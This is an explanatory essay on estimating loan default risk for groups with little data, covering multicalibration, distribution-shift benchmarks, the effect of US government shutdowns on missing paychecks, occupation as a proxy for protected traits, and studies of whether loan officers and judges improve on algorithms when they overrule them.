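Simple partial pooling puts each borrower in one group, but a midwife may also be self-employed and own her home. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed multicalibration, a standard for overlapping groups. For every group on a list, which can be very long, and every predicted risk *v*, the members who receive that prediction must have an average true risk within a small tolerance α of *v*.

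In their example, a lender gives everyone in a disadvantaged community the community's average risk. The estimates are calibrated for the community as a whole, but members who would reliably repay can't get loans. The estimates are not multicalibrated if any group on the list consists of those members.

The algorithm corrects an existing model step by step:

1. Divide the predictions into narrow bands, such as 18% to 22%.
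2. Look for a group and a band where the average prediction differs from the observed default rate by more than the tolerance.
3. Shift the predictions for those people by the difference. If self-employed borrowers with predictions near 20% default at 28%, add 8 points.
4. Check all groups again, because the shift may have disturbed the calibration of homeowners.
5. Stop when no group and band fail the check.

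The procedure must end because each correction reduces the model's mean squared error, which cannot fall below zero. But every check depends on the results of earlier ones, so the algorithm can correct for chance patterns in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this risk by adding noise to the observed rates, a technique from data privacy.

The guarantee holds with a number of past cases proportional to log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5), where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles this number. Halving the smallest group's share multiplies it by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. Later algorithms need fewer cases.

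*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes the minimum number of cases needed for multicalibration, apart from logarithmic factors. If the list of groups can grow as the lender demands a smaller error ε, this number grows with 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many cases instead of four. For a fixed list, a number proportional to 1/ε² is enough, but the multiplier can be large because 10 overlapping groups can divide borrowers into 1,024 combinations.

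The error measure in this result weights each group by its size. If midwives make up 1% of borrowers and their predictions are all 20 points too high, their group's error by this measure is only 0.002. A model can therefore meet a strict overall target and still be badly wrong about a small group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues similarly acknowledge that if few members of a group received loans in the past, there may be too little data for a meaningful guarantee.

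### When multicalibration helps

Ordinary models are often close to multicalibrated already. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran two multicalibration algorithms over 40,000 times on five tabular datasets of the kind lenders use. They measured calibration error in the worst-calibrated of 10 to 20 groups defined by features such as age, race and education. For models that tend to be calibrated from the start, such as logistic regression, the algorithms reduced this error by at most about 1 percentage point on four of the datasets and by 3 to 7 points on the fifth, which contains American mortgage applications.

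Poorly calibrated models, such as single decision trees, usually improved by 5 points or more. But isotonic regression, a standard method that recalibrates predictions across the whole population without using group membership, often did nearly as well.

Multicalibration also uses data that could have trained the original model. A neural network on the mortgage data had the best calibration in its worst-calibrated group when 40% of the training data went to the correction, but it was most accurate with 10%. Using 40% instead of 10% reduced accuracy by about 2%. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the way the algorithms repeatedly round predictions into bands.

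*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains from a newer method developed at Meta. The user supplies a list of features instead of a list of groups. The algorithm gives the original model's predictions to a set of decision trees as an extra feature, so the trees can find combinations such as "young, self-employed and predicted below 10%" where the predictions are off. It repeats this with the corrected predictions and stops when another round would make predictions on held-out data worse.

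Across 11 datasets, the method reduced the multicalibration error of a logistic regression by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression. In live tests at Meta, it beat a simple recalibration across the whole population for 24 of 27 models.

These results look better than those of Hansen and colleagues partly because the tests differ. Tax and colleagues checked a much larger set of automatically generated groups, and several of their datasets had over a million records. Their error measure reflects the strength of the statistical evidence for miscalibration, so even a small miscalibration can produce a high score in a large dataset. The gains were smallest on the two smallest datasets, at 3% on about 11,000 medical records and 4% on 30,000 credit-card borrowers. A lender with few records of the groups it worries about should probably expect gains closer to these small ones.

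### Tests on unfamiliar groups

Multicalibration covers groups that are in the data. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tests models on groups missing from the training data. In each of its 15 prediction tasks, a model learns from some groups and is then tested on another, such as patients with a different type of insurance. Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, fell by 1.3 percentage points for income in a new region and by 4.5 points for diabetes in people of a different race. It fell by 22.6 points for repayment of home-equity credit lines when the new applicants had a different level of risk according to an outside estimate.

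Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which well-tuned models did significantly worse or better on the new group, so the benchmark does not show how often performance drops on new groups. It is mainly useful for comparing remedies. They used it to test 19 methods, including several designed to generalise to new groups. Some of these penalise a model for behaving differently across the training groups, while others, called distributionally robust optimisation, fit the model to the worst case among populations similar to the training data.

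No method consistently beat boosted decision trees, an ordinary technique with no special handling for new groups, and none eliminated the drop in accuracy. The robust methods tended to shrink the drop by doing worse on familiar groups rather than better on new ones. Many of them also require someone to specify in advance which feature will distinguish the new group, and they need training data from at least two groups of that kind.

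Models that were more accurate on familiar groups were generally also more accurate on new ones, with a correlation of 0.81. Improving the ordinary model may therefore be the best option for a lender with no data on a new group.

Accuracy dropped most where the base rate differed most between the old and new groups. Methods designed for changing base rates did not help, and often reduced accuracy on both groups. This is consistent with the base-rate correction described earlier, because that correction uses an estimate of the new rate. The methods in the benchmark received no information about the new group, so they could not adjust for its particular base rate.

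Results from credit scoring are more encouraging. Casas and colleagues found that distributionally robust optimisation made lending models substantially fairer with almost no loss in performance. But they compared groups that the data already covered, so they did not test whether a model can learn about a small group from larger ones.

WhyShift, another benchmark from 2023, also found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones overall. Most of the shifts in its data were concept shifts. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which examines 7,650 pairs of places in American census data, explains why these shifts are common in tabular data. A photograph of a cat usually contains everything needed to recognise it, but a table leaves out many causes of the outcome. If those causes differ between places, the same row can correspond to different risks,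 and data from one place may reveal little about risk in another. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between concept shift and the loss of accuracy, though they describe their analysis of the causes as exploratory.

### What other groups' data cannot show

No method can accurately estimate risk for every new group. Suppose a lender has data on past borrowers, none of whom is a midwife. The lender could have the same data in a world where midwives default at a rate of 2% and in one where they default at a rate of 50%, so any method would give the same estimate in both. An estimate of 26% would be wrong by 24 percentage points in each world, and any other estimate would be wrong by more in one of them. More data on other borrowers would not help, because that data could also be the same in both worlds.

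To learn about midwives from other people, the lender has to assume some link between them. Partial pooling assumes that midwives' default rate comes from the same distribution as other occupations' rates. Treating midwives as a covariate shift assumes that a midwife is as likely to default as anyone else with the same file. Treating them as a label shift assumes that midwives who default have the same kinds of files as other defaulters, and that midwives who repay have the same kinds as other repayers. Each assumption may be reasonable, but data on other occupations cannot prove that it holds for midwives.

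Shai Ben-David and colleagues made this precise in 2010. They proved that a model's error rate on a new group is at most the sum of three terms:

1. its error rate on the old group;
2. a measure of how different the two groups' recorded features are;
3. the combined error rate, on both groups, of the single model that does best on the two together.

A lender can estimate the first term from past loans and the second from new applications. The third is large if applicants with the same file are low-risk in one group and high-risk in the other, because no single model can then be right about both. The lender needs outcomes from the new group to estimate this term, and without them it can only assume that the term is small.

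In another paper that year, Ben-David and other colleagues showed that learning about one group from another can fail even when people with the same file have the same risk in both. It can fail when no single model of the permitted kind suits both groups, even if they also look similar by the measure in the second term. If such a model exists but the groups look too different, the old data may not be enough to find it.

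A few outcomes from the new group can rule out a large error. Four defaults among 200 midwives rule out a true default rate of 50%, but they don't show whether the rate is 2% or 4%.

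## When does knowing a borrower's job or the date change the prediction?

Even without past outcomes for a group, a lender may know why its members' files look the way they do. Suppose a lender's model reads applicants' bank accounts, and one of its features is a missing paycheck. In the training data, 95% of people with a missing paycheck had lost their jobs, and 21% of those people defaulted. The other 5% still had jobs and got their pay late, and only 1% of them defaulted. The files don't record the reason, so the model learns the average:

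0.95 × 21% + 0.05 × 1% = 20%

Then Congress fails to pass a budget in time and the American government shuts down, which means that many agencies stop paying their staff until the dispute ends. Now 90% of the people with a missing paycheck are only waiting for their pay:

0.10 × 21% + 0.90 × 1% = 3%

A loan officer who follows the news can work this out, but the model still predicts 20%. More data from ordinary years would only make it more confident in that prediction. The psychologist Paul Meehl used the term "broken leg" for a rare fact that should outweigh a formula.

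If *s* is the share of these people who have lost their jobs, their average risk is 1% + *s* × 20 percentage points. The shutdown lowers *s* from 0.95 to 0.10, so the risk falls by 17 points. Knowing about the shutdown would not change the prediction if both reasons for a missing paycheck carried the same risk. In an ordinary month, it is hardly worth asking for the reason, because 19 out of 20 people would report a job loss, which would raise the estimate by only one point.

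If the lender's files recorded why each paycheck was missing, the shutdown would be a covariate shift, because the risk for each reason stays the same and only the mix of reasons changes. Without that record, it is a concept shift, and the base-rate correction makes the predictions worse. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 applicants have a missing paycheck in an ordinary month, and 2% of the other applicants default. If a small shutdown raised the number of missing paychecks to 2,000 with no extra job losses, the overall default rate would stay at about 2.2%. The confusion-matrix method, using missing paychecks as its flag, would estimate 14%.

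### Why the date alone is not enough

In the larger shutdown, job losses are still unchanged, but 9,500 applicants have a missing paycheck. Suppose 8,500 of them are federal workers waiting for their pay. The other 1,000 are not federal workers, and 950 of them are out of a job, as usual.

| What the lender knows | Risk for the federal worker | Risk for the other worker |
|---|---|---|
| The paycheck is missing | 20% | 20% |
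| The paycheck is missing, and there is a shutdown | 3% | 3% |
| The same, and who the employer is | 1% | 20% |

A lender that knows only the date would be far too lenient with people who have lost their jobs. The 3% is right on average but wrong for both groups. A term for each month, like the one in the simplified version of Upstart's index, has the same weakness because it moves everyone's odds together.

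Adding the employer to the model wouldn't be enough either. If the training data contain no shutdown, federal workers with missing pay are mostly people who left or lost their jobs, so the model learns to treat them like anyone else with missing pay. It would need a separate term for federal workers during shutdowns, but there have been few long shutdowns to estimate it from.

### What unpaid workers did in 2013

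The shutdown of 1 to 16 October 2013 came close to the hypothetical case. *How Individuals Respond to a Liquidity Shock* (Gelman, Kariv and colleagues, 2015) studied it using records from a budgeting app with about 1.5 million active users. The study compared affected federal workers with people on the same two-week pay schedule whose pay continued. The affected workers' pay fell by 40% for one pay period because the shutdown covered four of the period's ten working days. Their next paycheck made up the difference.

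The median worker's bank balance covered eight days of normal spending, and in the bottom third the typical balance on the day before payday was zero. In the week of the reduced paycheck, workers lost income worth 3.9 days of their average spending. They covered 47% of this from their bank balances, 44% by spending less, and most of the rest by putting off mortgage payments, credit card payments and transfers to other accounts.

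Most of the workers who delayed a mortgage payment still paid within the month it was due, which cost them nothing. American mortgage companies can't report a payment as late to the credit bureaus until it is at least 30 days overdue, so these delays would not have reached a credit file. Some people who already carried card debt skipped or reduced a card payment that was due during the shutdown. Their balances stayed high for a month or two and then returned to normal. Gelman and colleagues found no meaningful increase in late fees or interest.

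Bank account data would have shown a smaller paycheck, a mortgage payment not yet made, an unpaid card bill and a low balance. In ordinary times these signs occur together when someone is in financial trouble, so a model that used more of them could have made a larger error than one that used only the pay.

This evidence is about delayed payments, as Gelman and colleagues did not measure default. But the University of Michigan's *Why this federal shutdown will hit workers harder* (2019) reports that one of them, Matthew Shapiro, later said the shutdown had done workers little lasting damage because it ended quickly and they received their back pay. The House of Representatives had voted for back pay on 5 October, before the reduced paychecks went out, so workers and lenders could be fairly sure the money would come.

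### Looking for defaults

The next long shutdown lasted 35 days, from December 2018 to January 2019, and workers missed whole paychecks. Figures from the data company Black Knight don't clearly show the damage, because mortgage problems in Washington, DC, were already increasing before anyone missed a paycheck. The share of mortgages there that were behind on payments or in foreclosure rose by 28% in the six months to January 2019, more than in any state, but it had already risen by 21% in the six months to December.

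A delay can also enter the credit file and distort later predictions. Money magazine interviewed an airport security employee who had put his daily expenses on credit cards during that shutdown. His credit score was 740 before the shutdown and had recovered only to 693 by the time of the interview, although he had received his back pay. Nobody knows how many others this happened to. The credit bureaus have systems to limit such effects, according to the Consumer Data Industry Association's *Helping Consumers Impacted by a Federal Government Shutdown Avoid Credit Problems* (2025), but that association represents the bureaus.

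The shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days. Some lenders acted on what they knew about why borrowers were missing paychecks. CBS News' *As they miss paychecks, furloughed federal workers are taking out bank loans* reports that USAA, a financial company for military families, lent more than $365 million to over 119,000 federal employees in the first 30 days, without interest or fees. Each loan could equal one paycheck, up to $6,000, and borrowers had 90 days to repay. USAA would have lost about $73 million if 20% of the borrowers had repaid nothing, and less than $4 million if 1% had.

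These loans show what USAA expected, and perhaps how much it values its customers' goodwill, but not whether borrowers repaid. Navy Federal Credit Union, which ran a similar programme, also reduced its risk by taking repayment directly from borrowers' next paychecks.

The best default data come from the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that back about 31 million American mortgages. The figures below are from the November 2025 and fourth-quarter editions of FHFA's *Foreclosure Prevention & Refinance Report*. A forbearance plan lets a borrower pause or reduce payments for a time, and a loan is seriously delinquent if it is at least 90 days overdue or in foreclosure.

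| Month in 2025 | New forbearance plans | Loans 30 to 59 days late | Seriously delinquent loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 7,863 | 0.97% | 0.55% |
| October | 17,075 | 0.93% | 0.55% |
| November | 16,511 | 1.17% | 0.57% |
| December | 11,102 | 1.02% | 0.58% |

FHFA doesn't say why forbearance more than doubled, but the location of the loans points to federal workers. At the end of November, Maryland had 2,765 loans that had been in forbearance for less than three months, while California, with more than six times as many people, had 2,956. Maryland, Virginia and Washington, DC, together had 15% of these loans but have less than 5% of the country's population.

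Late payments jumped in November 2025 because the month ended on a Sunday, so payments that people made on time didn't register until December. ICE Mortgage Technology's *First Look at November 2025 Mortgage Data* (2025) notes that the same thing had happened in earlier years when November ended on a Sunday. The date alone is enough to change the prediction here because a weekend affects every borrower's payment in the same way, and a model could easily include this effect.

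FHFA's *Foreclosure Prevention, Refinance, and FPM Report* (2026) puts the serious delinquency rate at 0.59% at the end of March 2026, about the same as in early 2025. Serious delinquency could have risen sharply among federal workers without changing the national rate much, but the number of newly delinquent loans limits how large that rise could have been. About 1.4 million federal workers missed their full pay on 24 October. Suppose 300,000 of them had one of these mortgages. If 20% of those had become seriously delinquent, that would have added 60,000 loans to the 170,384 that already were. The actual increase in the fourth quarter was 9,054. Even if all 9,054 loans belonged to unpaid federal workers, that would be 3% of the 300,000.

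So the data are strong evidence against a risk of 20%, unless other borrowers' finances improved sharply at the same time, but they can't distinguish 1% from 3%. They also exclude mortgages backed by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Serious delinquency on FHA mortgages rose from 5.16% to 6.10% between December and March. Late payments had begun to rise the quarter before, and the National Mortgage Professional's *End Of FHA Relief Programs Contributes To Uptick In Q4 Delinquencies* reports that industry analysts saw the end of pandemic relief measures and an uneven job market as possible causes.

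Even a seriously delinquent borrower may be delaying payment rather than defaulting. FHFA counts borrowers who have stopped paying under a forbearance plan as delinquent, and it attributes part of the fourth quarter's increase in loans at least 60 days overdue to these plans. A lender that later trains a model on such loans may record an agreed pause as a failure to repay.

### When the explanation is wrong

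The loan officer has to assume that the back pay will come and that the job still exists. Both assumptions were fairly safe in 2013, but neither was in October 2025.

A 2019 law seemed to guarantee back pay after every shutdown, and CBS News still described it as an entitlement on the shutdown's thirtieth day. But earlier that month the White House budget office had drafted a memo arguing that furloughed workers had no automatic right to back pay, and President Trump said it would depend on who they were. The law that ended the shutdown did provide the money. A lender that had counted on back pay was right, but had less reason to be certain than the news would have given it in 2013.

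Working out who still had a government job was a bigger problem. Earlier in 2025 the government had offered its employees "deferred resignation", which let them stop working but stay on the payroll until the end of September. More than 150,000 accepted, according to Brookings' *After the 'fork'*. Their pay stopped on 30 September, the day before the shutdown began, so their bank accounts would have looked nearly the same as those of employees who went unpaid because of the shutdown.

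If all 150,000 were without pay in late October, they made up about 10% of the federal workers with missing paychecks, as in the hypothetical case. The formula then gives a risk of 3%, three times the estimate of a loan officer who attributed every missing paycheck to the shutdown. The true figure may be lower because some of these people had retired or found other work.

In the Washington area the share was probably higher. Brookings calculates that the region lost about 54,000 federal jobs in 2025, or 14.3%, mostly after September. If 14.3% of the federal workers with missing pay had lost their jobs for good, the average risk would be 3.9%. Private employment in the region also fell slightly, which made new jobs harder to find. So the surge of forbearance in Maryland and Virginia could include many people who were not waiting for back pay.

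How much this error matters depends on the decision. A lender that rejects anyone with a risk above 10% should still approve these workers unless more than 45% of them have lost their jobs. But a lender that sets its interest rate for a 1% risk would lose money if the risk were 3.9%.

Knowing roughly where someone works can also mislead. The rating agency KBRA counts over 350,000 federal workers around Washington and cites estimates that including contractors would raise that number by about half. A cleaner or programmer employed by a contractor may work in the same closed building as a federal employee but, unlike that employee, has no guarantee of back pay.

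How much a missing paycheck matters also depends on how long the shutdown lasts. Steven Tadelis, who also worked on the 2013 study, told the Washington Examiner that a delay of a week or so does no long-term harm to someone with a mortgage, but that "the picture changes" after more than a couple of weeks. The risk of a worker who is "merely paid late" may not stay at 1% for 43 days. Lenders may soon have to judge this again, because *December 11 Shutdown Deadline* (Farrington, 2026) reports that federal funding next runs out on 11 December 2026.

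### Newly qualified doctors

A borrower's job can also change the prediction in ordinary times. American doctors commonly finish medical school owing around $200,000. They then train as residents for three to seven years, starting at roughly $65,000 a year, before moving to jobs that usually pay well over $200,000. A new resident's file therefore shows debts of about three times her income and often a short credit history.

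Suppose 1,000 borrowers have files like this. Twenty are residents with a 1% risk of default, and the other 980 have a 15% risk. A model that doesn't know their occupations predicts a 14.7% risk for all of them, because nothing in the file distinguishes a resident from someone who borrowed as much for a degree that didn't lead to a good job.

A borrower's future salary matters more to a lender on a longer loan. A medical resident has to repay a two-year loan mostly from a resident's pay, so the case for a low risk rests on her job security and on federal plans that tie student-loan payments to income. On a 30-year mortgage, she can make most of the payments from a physician's higher salary if she finishes her training. Someone who leaves medical school after three years has most of the debt without the salary prospects, and a loan officer who hears only "medical school" could easily confuse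 that borrower with the resident.

Many American banks sell special mortgages to doctors. These typically require little or no down payment and give less weight to student debt, and some banks accept a signed job contract as proof of income. The banks and brokers that sell them often say that doctors rarely default. This is plausible, but independent figures are scarce, and the sellers' figures would describe only the doctors they approved. The existence of these loans is also weak evidence that doctors rarely default, since a bank may accept a higher risk now to win a customer who will be rich in ten years. Student-loan records come from a more neutral source, but student-loan payments can fall with the borrower's income, so a low default rate on those loans may not carry over to mortgages.

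Knowing about doctors' prospects gives a loan officer much less of a lasting advantage over a model than knowing about the shutdown does. Doctors' prospects change slowly, so a lender that records applicants' jobs, as Upstart does, will eventually have enough outcomes to estimate doctors' risk, and it can use partial pooling until then. The loan officer's knowledge is most useful when the file has no field for it or the situation is too new to have produced any outcomes.

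### When a job stands in for race, sex or class

Occupation can stand in for traits that lenders aren't allowed to consider, and this objection is more serious for some jobs than others. Nearly all midwives are women, so including midwifery in a model is almost the same as including sex. Federal employment is a much weaker stand-in for race. Brookings reports that 19% of federal workers identified as Black in 2023, compared with 13% of all workers. Only about 6% of American doctors identify as Black, and medical students come disproportionately from well-off families, so easier credit for doctors mostly helps people who already have advantages.

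Leaving occupation out can also disadvantage Black borrowers. In the shutdown example, the model without employer data predicts a 20% risk for federal workers, whose true risk is 1%. Black workers are overrepresented among federal workers, so this error affects Black borrowers more than others. Including the employer would correct it.

The reply is less convincing when occupation raises the estimate. Brookings found that in the year to November 2025, unemployment in the Washington area rose more than twice as much among Black workers as among white workers. A lender that responded to the layoffs by charging all federal workers more might predict accurately, but people who kept their jobs would pay for the losses of those who didn't, and Black borrowers would bear more than their share. This disagreement is about who should carry a real risk, so better data can't resolve it.

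A lender can at least test whether occupation helps predict default once the protected trait is accounted for. If midwives default less than other women with the same files, the job itself helps predict default, but if they default at the same rate, a term for midwives is only a proxy for sex. The test requires data on the trait. American lenders must ask for race and sex on most home-loan applications but generally may not ask on other loans, where an analyst has to infer race, as Blattner and Nelson did.

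A lender can often avoid the problem by recording a fact more directly related to repayment than occupation. "The employer has delayed this person's pay and is legally bound to make it up" explains the low risk better than "federal worker" does. It also covers a private employee whose company's payroll system broke down, and excludes a contractor who isn't owed back pay. The lender would need to ask every applicant with a missing paycheck why it is missing. If loan officers ask only the applicants they find sympathetic, the exception can lead to discrimination.

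American law allows lenders to consider occupation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, and against people who receive public assistance or have exercised their consumer-credit rights. Occupation isn't on the list, though a lender may not deliberately use it as a substitute for anything listed. A lender that refuses credit because of someone's job must give that as a reason.

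The law is less settled on rules that harm a protected group without intent to discriminate. The federal regulation under the act long allowed challenges to such rules unless they met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Its official commentary gave the example of a minimum income requirement, which was likely to be lawful if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness. By the same reasoning, a lender that considered a borrower's job would have needed evidence that the job predicts repayment, not just an assumption that doctors are safe. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to remove this test from the regulation. Rules for home loans can be challenged separately under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 covers unintended effects.

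## Do people improve on the model when they overrule it?

A loan officer who knows that a shutdown has delayed a paycheck can improve on the model, but officers also overrule models for much weaker reasons. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether overruling a model does more good than harm.

Paul Meehl started the argument with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared clinicians' judgments with simple formulas. Only about 20 such comparisons existed at the time, and they mostly favoured the formulas. But Meehl allowed for an exception. In his example, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. That person should ignore the formula, which has no term for broken legs because they are too rare in the past data.

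In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that people who are free to overrule a formula see such exceptions too often, so they make more wrong corrections than right ones.

Even a perceptive officer can be wrong most of the times they overrule the model. Suppose the model is badly wrong about 10 of 1,000 applicants because of unrecorded facts. The officer catches 9 of the 10, but also wrongly overrules the model on 5% of the other 990, or about 50 people. Only 9 of these 59 overrides (15%) are right. Overruling a prediction that someone will go out for the evening because they have a broken leg causes few such errors, since the injury is easy to verify and nearly certain to keep them home. An impression that an applicant is honest is harder to verify, and its connection to the outcome is less certain.

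In a later preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that at most 5% of 136 studies had found informal judgment more accurate than a statistical method. That comparison doesn't show how accurate people are when they see the formula's answer and choose when to overrule it. More recent studies have tested this in courts and lending companies.

### Scoring an override without every outcome

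A fair test of overrides compares default rates when the officer and the model approve the same number of applicants. An officer who rejects more applicants than the model will usually have fewer defaults, even if she is no better at predicting who will default.

Suppose an officer approves 800 of 1,000 applicants, and the model's cut-off is set so that it would also approve 800. Both might approve the same 700 people. The comparison then depends on the 100 people whom only the officer would approve and the 100 whom only the model would approve. If 12 of the officer's 100 default, she did better than the model only if more than 12 of the model's 100 would have defaulted. That number is unknown because she rejected those applicants, so there is no record of whether they would have repaid (the selective labels problem).

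Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this problem for bail judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. They studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The outcome was misconduct, meaning that a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested again. Which judge heard a case depended only on the time and the shift, so the judges' defendants were alike on average. The method has four steps:

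1. Take a judge who releases, say, 83% of defendants, and find the risk score that 83% of all defendants fall at or below. An algorithm with this cut-off would release the same share as the judge.
2. Among defendants at or below the cut-off, calculate what share each judge released and how many of those released committed misconduct.
3. Draw a line through these points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This gives the misconduct rate if everyone at or below the cut-off went free, which is what the algorithm would have done.
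4. Subtract this rate from the judge's actual misconduct rate.

For example, suppose judges who release 80% of these defendants see misconduct in 14% of them, and judges who release 90% see it in 15%. A line through these two points reaches 16% at full release. If the judge's own rate is 18%, her overrides have added 2 percentage points.

A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but prefers to release fewer people correctly scores zero on this test. The test's weak point is the third step, which assumes that the line continues in the same way up to 100%. In this city the line needed little extension, because judges released 88% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. A lender that rejects most applicants would have to extend its line much further, except among the safest applicants.

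Without the random assignment, the data would have shown almost nothing about what share of judges did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues also calculated that share under the two most extreme assumptions, that all detained defendants would have committed misconduct or that none would have. It could then be anything from 0% to 98%.

### What happened when judges overruled the algorithm

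The algorithm in this city adds up points for facts such as age and past convictions, and recommends detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants. Judges overruled 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of those to release.

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with following the algorithm at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. These estimates account for chance variation, but the data are too noisy to identify reliably which judges are in the 10% who beat the algorithm.

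The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is less likely that they were pursuing a different goal from the algorithm's, which would make the comparison unfair. The results were also similar when the study counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes. This makes bail a cleaner test than lending, where an officer may accept a risky loan to keep a good customer.

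The judges also had less opportunity to learn something new than a loan officer does. They generally decided before the hearing, based on a written report that included the risk scores. Hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, over video, and the judges typically asked the defendant nothing. The report did contain facts that the algorithm ignored, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness, but the judges had little chance to discover relevant facts that it left out.

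Overrides also have a mixed record in other fields, according to studies that Angelova and colleagues review. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who often overrode a hiring test hired worse employees. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) found that most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable medical justification. But Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know when a guideline does not apply.

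### Loan officers against machines

The clearest result against human judgment in lending comes from a randomised experiment on car loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared algorithmic and human underwriting and found that the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate, which would reduce a 10% default rate to about 9.3%. CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences* reports that the experiment covered 2 million applications in 40 states.

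People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, people's results were much worse, while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. The gap was also wider near approval thresholds where underwriters' interests were likely to conflict with the lender's.

This experiment compared human underwriting with machine underwriting, so it is only indirect evidence about overrides. Underwriters who do worse than an algorithm across all loans might still improve on it in the few cases where they have information it lacks.

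### A slider for adjusting the machine's score

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) directly tested the effect of letting people override a model. They worked with Credit2B, a company that scores business customers for suppliers who sell to them on credit. Its neural network predicts whether a customer will pay late, and turns the prediction into a credit score and a recommended credit limit. The researchers added a slider that let a supplier raise or lower the limit, with an instruction to use "your expertise and private information". They gave the slider to a random half of 428 suppliers, who together had almost 500,000 customers.

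This design avoids much of the problem of missing outcomes. Suppliers without a slider show how similar portfolios performed with less human adjustment, so there is no need to estimate what would have happened to each customer under the machine's limit. Those suppliers could still depart from the recommendations, but less easily. After the slider was introduced, the gap between actual lending and the recommended limit grew by 18% more among suppliers who had it.

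Customers of the suppliers with sliders later paid more promptly and had better credit scores. The reduction in credit risk came entirely from private firms with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms that used social media. Later credit scores are an imperfect measure of success, since a supplier could do well on them by anticipating what a scoring model would soon detect.

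When suppliers competed for the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks than those without it, but their later sales orders grew more. This may have been a sensible trade-off, but Costello and colleagues could not observe what the suppliers were trying to achieve, and the experiment was too short to show long-run effects. Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.

### Showing officers the model's reasons

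People may also override a model more selectively if they can see why it made its recommendation. *The Power of Disagreement* reports a field experiment in which Tian Lu and colleagues varied whether loan evaluators saw the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. As Lu describes the results in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, the algorithm was already very accurate, and people working with it did better than people or the algorithm alone. The gains came from a small number of corrections, and evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

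Seeing the algorithm's reasons helped evaluators choose better when to disagree with it, without making them disagree much more often. The useful overrides came mostly when those reasons seemed to contradict each other. A hypothetical example is a recommendation to reject an applicant whose highlighted features are nearly all favourable. Evaluators who saw the reasons rejected fewer good borrowers and did not approve significantly more bad ones.

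An officer who finds an inconsistency in the model's reasons learns that the model may have made a mistake with the facts it has, whereas a broken leg is a fact the model lacks. In the shutdown example, the model's reasons could be consistent and its estimate still wrong.

### A lender that brought its officers back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a company in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made all decisions from 2016 to 2020, and a fully automated system replaced them in 2021. In mid-2023 the company hired experienced officers from other institutions to make the final decision after seeing the system's recommendation. The researchers had access to what these officers wrote when they overruled the system.

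The company brought people back for two reasons. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the system could no longer offset high risk by charging more. Competition was also pushing the company to lend to a wider range of small businesses, for which soft information presumably matters more.

The system analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application to an officer at random. The officer talks online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, then makes a decision and must record the reasons.

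Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers were much more generous than the system, setting an average credit limit of about 162,000 yuan instead of 127,000, an interest rate of 14.5% instead of 18.2%, and a term of 25 months instead of 17. The system had recommended rejecting about 61% of the loans in the sample.

The average profit was 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms and an estimated 12,109 yuan on the system's. Per loan, the officers raised profit by an average of 0.21% of the amount lent, but they lowered it on 43% of loans. They seem to have earned more mostly by lending more, not by choosing more profitable terms. Relative to the average credit limit, profit was roughly 8.1% on the officers' terms and 9.5% on the system's.

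The estimate for the system also depends on Chen and colleagues' questionable assumption that a borrower would have been equally likely to default on the system's terms. Miao Liu objects to this assumption in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. Suppose the system recommended lending 100,000 yuan, the officer lent 200,000, and the borrower defaulted because the payments were too large. The calculation would count a default on the smaller loan as well, so it hides much of the harm done by the most damaging overrides.

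Chen and colleagues found similar patterns among loans with a low risk of default, where this assumption matters less. They could not study defaults directly, because the company almost always recovered the money it lent. Its methods include contacting a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy. A lender that loses most of a defaulted loan could get quite different results from the same overrides.

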